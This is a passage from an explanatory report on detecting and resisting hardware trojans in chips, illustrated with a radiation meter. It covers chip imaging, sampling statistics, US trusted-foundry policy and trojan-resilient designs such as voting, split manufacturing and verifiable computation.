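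The study covers only one kind of image, taken from the back of the chip, and only attackers who swap one library cell for another, not those who change dopants. All four chips are purely digital. Engineers draw many parts of an analog-to-digital converter individually, so an inspector may not have 50 copies of a part to average. A measuring instrument's converter could therefore be harder to check than its processor.

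### How many chips to destroy

Taking apart one chip is enough if the foundry altered the masks for the whole delivery, but a careful attacker would rig only some of the chips. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images*, point out that a foundry might pay for a second set of masks if the trojan were valuable enough. The foundry could then mix a few chips from those masks into an otherwise clean delivery.

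Suppose a of the N chips in a batch are rigged, and the owner destroys t chips at random with an inspection that never misses. Each rigged chip escapes with probability 1 − t/N, so the chance that all of them escape is about

(1 − t/N)^a

To be 99% sure of including at least one rigged chip in the sample, an inspector has to destroy a share of 1 − 0.01^(1/a) of the batch, where a is the number of rigged chips. That share is about 9% if the batch has 50 rigged chips, 60% if it has five, and 99% if it has one. *TPAD* covers the same three cases and gives slightly lower figures for the first two.

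Even in the easiest case, with 50 rigged chips in a batch of 100,000, the owner would have to destroy about 8,800 chips. If each took 36 hours to photograph, as the 28-nanometer chip in Bochum did, a single microscope would need 36 years.

An owner who needs only one meter is in a much better position. Suppose they buy 100 chips, destroy ten at random and put one of the other 90 in the meter, also chosen at random. A foundry that rigs one chip will probably escape discovery, but that chip has only a 1% chance of being used in the meter. Rigging more chips raises that chance but makes discovery more likely. The foundry does best by rigging about nine, which gives it a 3.7% chance of getting a trojan into the meter unnoticed. In a batch of 1,000 or more, destroying 40 chips keeps the chance below 1%, however many the foundry rigs.

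A simple chip also makes inspection faster. At the rate for the 90-nanometer chip, the microscope would photograph 10,000 cells in about 45 minutes, so 40 chips of that size would take about 30 hours, plus preparation time. A well-equipped laboratory could realistically do this. However, the calculation applies to only one meter. If the owner installed all the remaining chips in a network of meters, a single rigged chip that escaped the sample would be in one of those meters.

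### Looking inside without taking the chip apart

Sampling would be unnecessary if the owner could photograph every chip and still use it. X-rays travel far enough into a chip to show its inner layers, unlike electrons. A scanner can combine X-ray pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image, as a hospital CT scanner does.

No X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show single transistors. Ptychography avoids this limit by moving the sample through the beam in small steps, so that the illuminated spots overlap. A detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each spot, and a computer works out a structure that fits all the patterns. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) used this method to image parts of a commercial 7-nanometer chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers, which was enough to study single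 transistors. They took many short exposures at each spot and corrected for a slight wobble in the beam.

The researchers describe their X-ray imaging method as non-destructive, but preparing the sample destroyed the chip. According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, they used a beam of ions to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometers wide. *BeST* (2026) imaged part of a commercial 40-nanometer microcontroller, a small processor of the kind a meter might use, which also required exposing the chip and thinning it from the back.

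In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used laminography, a related method that can scan a flat chip up to 1.2 centimeters on a side without cutting out a piece. As in the Bochum test, they altered part of the layout file and compared it with their images. Their software found the mismatch, which was in the chip's lowest layer of wiring. The demonstration covered only a small area, so it gives no error rate. The same instrument can detect some doping elements by the X-rays they give off, which might eventually help expose dopant trojans.

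These X-ray experiments used synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory alternative that the team built at NIST from a modified electron microscope. Its electron beam produces X-rays by hitting a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. A new detector cut the time needed to scan a region from 240 hours to about 10. But the researchers first removed all but six layers of the circuit, so this sample could not have gone back into service either. They write that the chip industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometers.

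Two cheaper or faster methods show less detail. Huang (2023) shone infrared light through the silicon at the back of a chip and photographed the circuit with a lightly modified digital camera. Ashok and colleagues placed a diamond on the chip. Tiny defects in the diamond glow under green light, and the glow changes with the magnetic field from the chip's currents, so a camera can map those currents.

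The last column of this table scales each result up to a square millimeter, about the size of the 28-nanometer chip in Bochum, assuming that the time grows in proportion to the area.

| Method | Resolution | Area scanned | Time taken | Time for 1 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | Piece under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | Over 230 years |
| X-ray laminography, fine | 19 nm | Spot 40 µm across | 60 hours | 5.4 years |
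| X-ray laminography, coarse | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 14 days |
| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | 25 × 10 µm | 10 hours | 4.6 years |
| Infrared | About 1 µm | 0.8 mm wide per picture | One picture | A few pictures |
| Magnetic imaging | 5–10 µm | About 4 × 4 mm | 1–5 minutes | 1–5 minutes |

X-ray imaging should get faster. Physics Today (2024) reported that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. At that speed, a square millimeter would still take about six years. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that two hours would have been enough for an image of similar quality, which would cut their figure to about 11 months. Holler and colleagues expected better equipment to deliver 10,000 times as much usable X-ray light, enough to scan a square millimeter at 50 nanometers in under 30 hours. Five years later, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues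 (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, still described X-ray methods as too slow for large-scale chip inspection. For now, X-rays are more useful for examining a suspicious spot than for showing that a whole delivery is free of Trojans.

Magnetic imaging is fast enough to check every chip, but it measures currents and cannot show the circuits' shapes. Ashok and colleagues could detect triggers as small as 0.5% of the circuit's logic. In a circuit of a million gates, that would be 5,000 gates, far more than most trojans need. They tested only FPGAs, after opening the cases, and left out analog and dopant trojans.

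Infrared imaging is the most practical method for an ordinary owner. bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes Huang's machine, which photographs patches of silicon 0.8 millimeters wide and stitches the pictures together. A later open-source design costs less than $1,000 but resolves only about 3.5 micrometers. Infrared pictures can't identify single gates, so a small trojan like A2 could go unnoticed. Huang instead uses them to rule out large blocks of extra circuitry, such as a hidden circuit that gives the right answers during a self-test. This makes a self-test more convincing, because it is harder for the foundry to fake.

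Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build optical markers into cells so that different types look different in infrared pictures. If this works on production chips, an owner could inspect the chip that goes into the meter, as well as others from the same batch.

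## How does the United States secure chips it can trust?

Someone who needs one radiation meter can take 40 chips apart and have good reason to trust the next one. The US Department of Defense can't do this for every chip it buys, because it needs many kinds of chips and keeps its weapons in service for decades. Since 2004 it has mainly tried to find makers it can trust. It pays a commercial foundry for secure production and accredits other companies that handle chips on their way to the customer. More recently, it has started asking for evidence about the chips themselves.

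### The contract with IBM

The NSA used to have its own chip plant, which National Semiconductor ran from 1990 (Blessing, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, 2025). The plant fell behind commercial factories. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005) puts the initial cost of modernizing it at $1.7 billion, which was "beyond NSA's means".

In October 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program the next year and signed a contract with IBM. IBM was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips they needed, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

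The government could renew the contract each year for up to ten years. It paid a fixed annual amount for a set number of prototype and production runs, and lost any it didn't use. It also paid for secure communications equipment and building work so that IBM's plants in Vermont and New York could handle classified designs. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) shows planned spending of about $549 million over seven years, with about half each from the department and the NSA. That was less than a third of the cost of modernizing the NSA's plant.

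*High Performance Microchip Supply* (February 2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, explained why the program mattered. It warned that as chipmaking moved overseas, adversaries could steal secrets from military designs or put trojans in the chips. The board concluded that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", and that neither electrical tests nor reverse engineering could reliably reveal a change. That conclusion was reasonable in 2005, but the imaging tests in Bochum have since weakened it, at least for an owner who has the layout file and can spare some chips.

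The board estimated that the department used only 1–2% of the world's chips. It welcomed the IBM contract as a temporary measure but wanted the government to do more to keep advanced factories in the country. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented. He supported the trusted foundry but argued that the industry was healthy and profitable and did not need the department to rebuild it.

The board's report also contains a draft purchasing rule that would require the department to have its custom chips made at a trusted foundry in the United States. The draft exempts off-the-shelf chips, FPGAs bought as standard parts, and custom analog chips with no digital logic. It would therefore have covered a custom processor in a radiation meter but not the sensor's analog circuits, where Wang and colleagues later hid their trojans.

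### What accreditation checks

In 2006 the department began to accredit suppliers besides IBM. Its chip agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), now accredits companies for design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing, as well as brokers who buy and sell chips. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence from assessing the integrity of the people and processes involved. Companies need security clearances for their sites and staff. They must also keep an unbroken chain of custody, guard against interruptions in supply, and protect the chips from tampering and reverse engineering.

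For the radiation meter, cleared staff would oversee the masks and wafers at the foundry. The foundry would then send the wafers to an accredited packaging plant, with a record of who held them at each point. Under the IBM contract, fewer people needed clearances if the plant was more automated, because fewer people had a chance to tamper with wafers that were moved by machine.

None of this involves examining the circuit on a finished chip. In 2023 the Air Force's chief scientist led a review of the program by 27 experts from government, industry and universities. They concluded that the Trusted Foundry system "assumes but does not verify that commercial best practices assure integrity" (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). The panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not sabotaged production,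 but impossible to prove. The IBM contract's performance target was that delivered chips meet IBM's standard commercial requirements, and a processor containing A2 could probably have met them.

Vetting still makes an attack harder. An outsider would have to recruit someone with a clearance, and the custody records make it difficult to swap the chips later. Secrecy also helps, because an attacker who doesn't know what a chip is for will struggle to choose a useful payload.

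But clearances don't stop every insider. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI held high-level clearances while spying for Moscow. Accreditation also reassures only people who trust the US government. A foreign inspector who knew that the CIA had once secretly owned Crypto AG would want better evidence than an American security clearance.

### When IBM gave up its factories

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor belonged to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The business was in such poor shape that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it, according to Coleman. The companies completed the deal in July 2015, after US regulators approved it.

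The department had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM by August 2014, and 15 of them could make chips. None offered technology as advanced as IBM's, and Mak reported that defense companies had made little use of them. Mak told Congress that the department had no near-term alternative to IBM's former plants. The Defense Science Board had called for a long-term plan ten years earlier, but the department still relied on one company.

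The government transferred the contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. By 2016 there were 72 accredited suppliers, 22 of them full-service foundries, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. But in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing processes more advanced than 12 nanometers. The next year it agreed to sell its plant in East Fishkill, New York, which the government had budgeted money to secure.

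In September 2023 the department awarded GlobalFoundries the third ten-year contract in the series. The widely reported $3.1 billion is the contract's ceiling, and the initial award was $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023). DMEA had accredited the company's 12-nanometer process that spring. As of August 2023, the department had no plan to accredit a more advanced process, so designers who wanted the newest technology had to look beyond the accredited processes.

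IBM has continued to work on security for the program. It received a $275 million contract in 2019 (Washington Technology, *IBM awarded $275M DOD semiconductor security contract*, 2019) and another in 2024 worth up to $576 million. The second contract's sites include Bromont in Canada, where IBM packages chips (Washington Technology, *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract*, 2024). Canada is a close ally, but using a Canadian site shows how hard it is to keep every step in one country.

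Small orders are a persistent problem. A National Academies study found that companies in the program often struggle to meet the department's requirements or earn a return on its orders, according to Fortune (2024). The study, *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), adds that the program has limited the department's choice of partners. Defense contractors have often obtained waivers from the rules because of cost or schedule, according to Blessing. The rules also exclude ordinary commercial chips, which make up the vast majority of the chips in the department's systems.

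Some of these criticisms matter less for a radiation meter. A simple meter could use a 90-nanometer process, which would also make its chips easier to inspect under a microscope. Its owner would still struggle to find a foundry willing to make only 100 chips. DMEA's access office helps by arranging for several small customers' designs to be made on the same wafer.

### Is the foundry the weak point?

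Coleman's panel thought the government had been protecting the wrong part of the process. For each stage, the panel rated the chance that someone would alter a custom military chip, given the safeguards already available. It considered the consequences severe at every stage.

| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High |
| Checking the design | Medium | Medium-high |
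| Making masks | Low | Medium-low |
| Making wafers | Low | Medium-low |
| Packaging | High | High |
| Testing finished chips | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High |

The panel argued that it would be extremely difficult for an attacker to alter a chip or its manufacturing process undetected in a modern factory. It advised the department to spend more on protecting design, packaging and testing, and not to prioritize extra security for masks and wafers.

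Sisejkovic and colleagues reached a different conclusion, naming foundries as well as design houses among the greatest threats. The two groups disagree partly because Sisejkovic and colleagues' scores leave out the factory's own controls, which the panel considered. The panel included people from the chip industry, who know those controls well but also have an interest in defending them.

The A2 experiment shows that a trojan of its kind would be hard to find after the chip is made. It doesn't show that an insider could easily put one in, because Yang and colleagues added the trojan to their own layout before sending it to be made, so nobody had to get it past a foundry's staff and records. The panel's low rating applies to the most advanced factories, which are highly automated, but a meter's chip would probably come from an older plant, where people handle more of the work.

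### Evidence about the chip

The department has also paid for research into ways of checking chips directly. In late 2007 its research agency, DARPA, issued contracts for a three-year program called Trust in Integrated Circuits, or TRUST. Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* reported hopes that the program would produce a "guaranteed method" of telling whether a chip had been compromised. According to Defense Industry Daily, a second program followed, called Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS). Its goal was to find ways to work out what a chip does without its full design, and to estimate how long the chip would last.

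DARPA's SHIELD program, which began in 2014, dealt with counterfeits. Its goal was a chip about a tenth of a millimeter wide that manufacturers could place inside a component's package to prove where the component came from. The chip would help a buyer detect a component swapped during distribution, but not a trojan that the real manufacturer had built in, because that component would still be authentic.

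The United States does not yet have a guarantee that its chips can be trusted. Coleman's panel found in 2023 that US security agencies still lacked the tools, standards and staff to deal comprehensively with the most advanced chips.

IBM's departure made the search for alternatives more urgent. The Defense Department responded by starting a program on trusted and assured microelectronics, according to NSWC Crane (2017), the Navy center that helped lead it. A later Defense Science Board task force rejected a government-owned foundry as too expensive and recommended a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust (Circuits Assembly, *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*).

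The department's main approach was called microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Chip factories already keep detailed records to catch manufacturing faults. Under this approach, reviewers search those records for signs of tampering, such as a batch that waited longer than expected or went through different steps from the others. They also examine the design data. The panel disliked the name because it thought people could judge assurance from evidence but not measure it.

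The approach began with a military GPS receiver. No accredited foundry could make the chip it needed, and officials refused to exempt the project from the rules. The project's managers spent more than two years finding other safeguards and getting them approved. For instance, they proposed leaving military features out of the chip until after manufacture, so that the foundry would never see them. Reviewers then found that suppliers had withheld some bought-in design blocks for licensing reasons, which limited how far the reviewers could rebuild the design and check it independently.

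A pilot project tested the approach on three chips: a space processor, a digital transceiver and a chip that combined analog and digital circuits. Intel made two and GlobalFoundries made the third. The companies already collected nearly all the data reviewers wanted. The reviews uncovered inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design phase. But the companies supplied data in different formats and were reluctant to share trade secrets, and the reviewers struggled with the volume of data. The pilot tested only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance and did not cover packaging. The reviewers had not finished reviewing the manufacturing data when the panel reported.

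A larger difficulty is that the foundry supplies the manufacturing records. One dishonest employee might be unable to alter them all, but a foundry whose managers took part in the attack could provide false ones that show nothing wrong. Even accurate records might not reveal a trojan. Once someone has altered a mask, every wafer can go through the normal steps on schedule, and only inspecting the mask or the chip will reveal the change. For the highest level of integrity, the panel suggested having independent experts check the design before fabrication and a government laboratory physically examine the chips afterward.

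The panel recommended combining this approach with the Trusted Foundry program. Manufacturing data can help show that a chip matches its design, which a security clearance can't do, but the data can't keep a classified design secret.

### Instruction 5200.50

The Department of Defense made evidence part of its official policy on June 27, 2025, when it issued Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*. The instruction defines trusted microelectronics as parts that the department "can trust to function as intended". They must also be free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or by accident, at any time in the system's life.

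This definition covers more than hardware trojans, because it doesn't require malice. The ProASIC3's hidden access would violate it even if Actel meant that access only for use in the factory. Nobody could prove that a complex chip meets the definition, either. Coleman's panel had used a more practical one, which required chips to be free of known vulnerabilities.

The instruction requires the heads of the military services and defense agencies to buy custom-designed or custom-made chips from DMEA-accredited suppliers "when available", and in line with an older instruction, 5200.44. According to Blessing, the 2024 version of 5200.44 requires them to approve purchases from any other supplier.

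For their chip needs in general, they can use one or more of three routes:

- Accredited suppliers.
- Evidence-based assurance, which the instruction defines as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data.
- Other risk-based methods that the head of the service or agency has approved, after considering the factors in Instruction 5200.44.

Suppose the Navy wanted a radiation meter. If the meter needed a custom chip, the Navy would have to use an accredited supplier when one was available, and one probably would be for a 90-nanometer chip. If the designers chose an off-the-shelf processor, the Navy could collect evidence about that processor instead. The Secretary of the Navy could also approve another way of managing the risk, such as using processors from two manufacturers and comparing their readings.

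The first two routes overlap. The instruction lists five kinds of evidence to consider, among other factors: how the designers manage bought-in blocks, the chip's security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits, and the use of an accredited supplier. An official could count accreditation as evidence for a chip, although DMEA's accreditation concerns the supplier's people and processes. The instruction does not require imaging, set a minimum number of chips to examine, or specify how small a change the tests must detect.

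Blessing notes that the department has published no thresholds for how much trust a chip needs, and that officials can still waive the requirements. There is a case for leaving the thresholds open, since nuclear weapons and office equipment need very different levels of protection, as Coleman's panel pointed out. But without minimum standards, a manager with a tight schedule can accept weak evidence.

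Congress had asked for firmer rules in a defense law for the 2020 fiscal year, which told the department to set security standards by January 1, 2021, for the chips and related services it buys. The department missed the deadline, and the panel found the work unfinished in August 2023. Instruction 5200.50 implements a different legal provision, which Congress passed in 2016 and amended in 2021.

### Intel and the newest chips

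Evidence that a chip can be trusted matters most when no accredited foundry can make it. In 2024 the government awarded Intel $3 billion for the Secure Enclave program, which is meant to give the military access to advanced chips made in the United States. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production. According to Fortune, the Pentagon had planned to pay for most of the program but withdrew. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* calls the award a necessary first step but not enough to meet the military's needs.

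In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% in the company, paid for partly with Secure Enclave money. The stake gives the government a financial interest in Intel's survival, which it did not have in IBM's chip business, but it doesn't guarantee that Intel will keep making the chips the military wants. Blessing warned in November 2025 that Intel might not stay committed to 18A, its newest manufacturing process at the time, and that its foundry business might not succeed commercially. Funding under the CHIPS Act was also due to end in 2026.

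Blessing recommends that the department prepare alternatives and get regular updates on Intel's plans, so that chip designers have time to move to another process. A new process usually requires a new layout and new masks, so much of the evidence about the old chip would not apply to the new one.

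## Can sound results come from chips that nobody trusts?

Accreditation, testing and imaging cannot establish with certainty that a chip is clean. Keeping trojans out is no easier. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* examined more than 60 layouts, including ones whose designers had tried to leave no room for extra circuitry. Even the effective defenses left an attacker tens to thousands of ways to add a trojan. Some researchers therefore assume that a system contains rigged chips, and design it to give correct results anyway or to stop before it gives a wrong one. Such a system still relies on something, such as a second factory or a small checking chip.

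### Majority votes

The simplest design uses chips from several makers to do the same job and takes the majority answer. Suppose the radiation meter has three processors, each from a different maker, and displays the reading that at least two of them agree on. Suppose each maker has a 10% chance of having rigged its chip, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two have done so is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three have is 0.1%. Rigged chips therefore form a majority 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a meter with one chip.

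The makers may not be independent, though. One intelligence service could have agents at all three, or all three could have bought the same rigged block of RTL. If there is a 5% chance that one party controls all three chips, the risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%. Adding more makers does little to reduce it: with five, the risk from independent tampering falls to 0.9%, but the total is still 5.8%.

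The chance that one attacker controls both chips is an even larger part of the problem than these figures suggest. The meter would display a false reading only if both chips gave the same wrong number at the same moment. A single attacker could easily arrange this, but two attackers who don't know about each other would probably build different trojans. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) calls collusion between foundries a distinct possibility because so few make the most advanced chips.

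The circuit that counts the votes must also be free of Trojans. It needs very few gates, so it is much easier for the owner to inspect than a processor.

### Sharing a secret key

A cryptographic key can stay secret even if only one of the chips that generate it is honest. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system in which no chip ever holds the whole key. Each chip picks a random number, keeps it secret and calculates a public value from it. Adding up the public values gives a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages or check signatures. The matching private key is the sum of the secret numbers, which the chips use together without revealing them.

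Before the chips exchange public values, each chip sends the others a short digest of its value, which prevents it from changing that value later. Without this step, a rigged chip could wait for the other values and choose its own to cancel them out, producing a key that the attacker knew.

If each of k independent makers has a chance p of having supplied a bad chip, the key is safe with probability 1 − pᵏ. With three makers and p at 0.1, that is 99.9%. A 5% chance that one party controls all three would reduce it to about 94.9%. Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 chips, and the computing overhead for decryption and signing was under 1%. But k is the number of independent makers, so 120 chips from one foundry would be no safer than one chip. The owner also has to trust the software on the chips and the person who chooses the chips, and a rigged chip can halt the system by failing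 to take part.

A radiation meter could use Myst to sign its readings, so that recipients could tell which meter they came from. However, Myst signs whatever an authorized computer sends it. If a rigged processor turned a count of 255 into 135, Myst would produce a valid signature for 135.

### Splitting a chip between two factories

Split manufacturing is meant to keep the attacker from understanding the chip. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted plant then adds the upper layers, which are coarser, so its equipment can be older. Workers at the foundry see all the gates but only some of the connections between them, so it is harder for them to find a wire worth attacking.

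*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea to a proposal that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made to DARPA around 2006. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later supported much of the work. Researchers have made test chips this way with almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5%. In practice, it is difficult to find two factories with compatible processes and owners who are willing to cooperate. Splitting the chip lower down hides more connections, but memory blocks typically use four or five layers of wiring, so a low split can mean redesigning them.

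Design tools give away some of the hidden connections. They place connected cells close together, because short wires save space and time, so an attacker can guess that each loose end belongs with the nearest suitable one. In 2013 the first such attack recovered an average of 96% of the hidden connections in a set of small circuits. A later attack, called network flow, matches all the loose ends at once. It also uses the facts that a gate can drive only a limited load and that a wire usually heads toward its destination. Perez and Pagliarini collected results for circuits of different sizes:

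| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, circuit divided into blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
| Nearest match, undivided circuit | 3,513 | 42% |
| Network flow | 3,513 | 93% |
| Nearest match, undivided circuit | 94,249 | Under 1% |
| Network flow | 94,249 | 17% |
| Search based on cell positions | 847,000 | 5.5% |

Attacks have improved since. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on other layouts. When the split was just above the lowest wiring layer, the neural network was 1.21 times as accurate as the network-flow attack and took less than 1% of the time. Other researchers used a logic solver to reconstruct a circuit equivalent to the 94,249-gate one. Such solvers usually need a working copy of the chip to check guesses against, which an attacker may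 not have while the foundry is making the first batch.

The low figures for large circuits are less reassuring than they look, because they measure how much of the design a thief could copy, while someone adding a trojan may need to identify only one wire. In the 847,000-gate circuit, one method narrowed the possible matches for each loose end to a list that contained the right one 82% of the time. Mavroudis and colleagues include split manufacturing among the defenses that A2 can evade. Split manufacturing would also protect a simple meter less than a large processor, because a small circuit is easier to reconstruct.

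Designers can make the guessing harder by moving cells away from their natural positions or putting more wires in the hidden layers. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) reports that the network-flow attack defeated most earlier protections. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) proposes locking the untrusted part of the chip with a secret key, which the trusted plant supplies through its wiring. Split manufacturing also depends on nobody stealing the netlist. An attacker who has it already knows every connection, and Perez and Pagliarini consider the protection worthless in that case.

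### Checking every output

A foundry can damage a chip without understanding it. *TPAD* adds circuits that check for wrong values while the chip is in use, so they can catch a trojan that stayed dormant throughout testing.

The main check uses parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. One added circuit predicts the parity of certain output bits from the chip's inputs. Another calculates the parity of the actual output and raises an alarm if the two differ. If the check always covered the same known group, a trojan could flip two bits in it and leave the parity unchanged. TPAD therefore uses several randomly chosen groups. With r groups, the probability that a change to many bits goes undetected is about 1/2ʳ, or 12.5% for three groups and 0.4% for eight.

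The foundry must not learn which bits are in which group. The owner can choose the groups after manufacture by setting switches on the chip, or use split manufacturing to hide them. A trojan could also block the alarm, so the checkers continually send a changing pattern to a monitor, which treats any departure from the expected pattern as an attack. A trusted foundry can make the monitor with an older process.

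TPAD's best-known result comes from a data-compression chip fabricated in a 65-nanometer process with split manufacturing. The chip checks its output by decompressing it and comparing the result with the original data. The researchers imitated trojans by flipping random stored bits at random times, and the chip detected 99.998% of the flips. The ones it missed made the compression less efficient but did not corrupt the data.

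Random flips imitate an attacker fairly well only if the attacker doesn't understand the design. Compression is also unusually easy to check. For a general-purpose processor, simulated detection rates ranged from 87.5% to 99.6%, depending on the number of parity groups. The checks increased the processor's area by 114% to 165% and its power use by 34% to 61%. If the set of groups is fixed, the checks catch a trojan that always flips the same bits either the first time or never.

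The researchers also designed a check for circuits that calculate a Fourier transform, which many instruments use to break a signal into its frequencies. A common test for accidental faults compares the signal's total energy before and after the calculation. A trojan could pass that test by swapping two outputs, which would move a peak to the wrong frequency without changing the total. TPAD instead multiplies the signal and its transform by a matching pair of secret patterns and compares the two sums. In simulation, the check caught 99% of logic changes and added only 7.4% to the circuit's area, including protection for its inputs and outputs. It has to tolerate rounding errors, so it would miss a small enough falsification.

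TPAD assumes that the RTL is clean and that honest people assemble the system. It isn't designed to stop a trojan that leaks data through radio signals or power use while every output stays correct.

### Proofs from an untrusted chip

The design in *Verifiable ASICs* protects against any wrong output, however the attacker caused it. A fast ASIC (a chip made for a particular job) from an untrusted foundry does the calculation and proves that each result is right. A slower chip from an older, trusted foundry checks the proof. The checker could instead be a processor made before anyone worried about trojans, an idea that designers of inspection devices have also used.

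The calculation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications, each using the results of the layer before. The trusted chip sends a random challenge about the final layer. The correct response depends on the values one layer earlier, so the trusted chip can turn the response into a statement about that layer and send another challenge. It repeats this back to the inputs, which it already knows. If the output was wrong, the untrusted chip has to give a false response at some layer and support it with more false ones, which will almost certainly conflict with the real inputs.

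Wahby and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a wrong output passes. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations each on 61-bit numbers, that chance is less than one in a quadrillion. This limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the whole design.

The saving is much less impressive. If half of those operations are multiplications, the trusted chip needs about 100,000 multiplications to check the result and about 164,000 to calculate it itself. Wahby and colleagues found that the two chips together beat a chip made with the trusted factory's technology only if the untrusted process was more than a decade ahead and the job involved tens of thousands of operations. With a 350-nanometer trusted chip and a 7-nanometer untrusted one, the pair did two to three times better at best. These figures come from simulations and a cost model, not manufactured chips.

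The trusted chip also needs a supply of data prepared in advance. In one example, someone has to deliver a new 10-terabyte drive of it every day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the original resource estimates left out the work of preparing this data. A rigged chip can also stop the system at any time by sending bad proofs.

This approach is a poor fit for a radiation meter. Comparisons, such as whether a reading is at least 150, take many additions and multiplications to express. A simple meter also does so little arithmetic that it doesn't need a fast chip. An owner with access to a trusted 350-nanometer factory could have the whole processor made there.

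### Hiding the end of the tests

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) describes a method called testing amplification, which keeps a trojan from detecting any input that might trigger it or when testing ends. The method works even if one dishonest company makes almost all the chips, so it avoids the main weakness of voting.

To guard against special inputs that trigger a trojan, a small trusted chip called the master splits each input into three random-looking shares. If the count is 150, the shares might be 37, 201 and 168, which add up to 406, or 150 after subtracting 256. Any one share could belong to any count from 0 to 255. Three untrusted chips do the calculation on the shares, exchanging messages through the master, which combines their results. None of the three sees the real count, so a trojan in one of them can't detect the count that is meant to trigger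 it.

To counter triggers that count how often the chip has run, the owner tests each group of three chips a random number of times, up to a limit t, and then uses the group at most n times. A trojan has to activate after testing ends but before the chip goes out of use, and its designer can't know when testing will end. The chance of getting the timing right is at most about n/t for a single chip.

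The master can also take a majority vote among several groups. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, give this limit on the chance of a wrong output from λ groups:

(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

The exponent is half the number of groups, rounded up. Suppose the meter's owner wants 1,000 readings and tests each group up to a million times. Five groups, or 15 chips, would reduce the chance of any wrong output to about one in 16 million. The owner tests the same chips that go into the meter, which isn't possible when inspection destroys a sample of the batch.

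Bronchain and colleagues built one group from commercial FPGAs, with $120 of components, and used it for AES encryption. They estimated that 13 groups costing $640 could encrypt a billion bits after a week of testing, with a chance of error below 1 in 2⁸⁹. This assumes faster connections between the chips than the prototype had. The master would need only a few hundred gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits, so its owner could examine it closely. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their paper's first theorem in 2020, after this estimate appeared.

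The guarantee expires after n uses, which may be acceptable for an inspection that takes 1,000 readings but not for a monitor that runs for years. It also covers only triggers that arrive through the chip's normal inputs or depend on how many times the chip has run. It does not cover a trigger that responds to temperature, as A2's can.

*Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, offers a simpler version that works with ordinary chips, including ones already made. The master sends the same input to a random subset of 12 copies and checks that their answers match. If the owner tests each copy up to T times, trojans that falsify many more than one output in T will almost certainly be caught. The proof requires a circuit without memory and independent inputs. The paper notes that rare inputs arriving in bursts can break the guarantee. A radiation meter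 receives such bursts, since a strong source produces a run of high counts that the meter may never otherwise record.

### When the input is false

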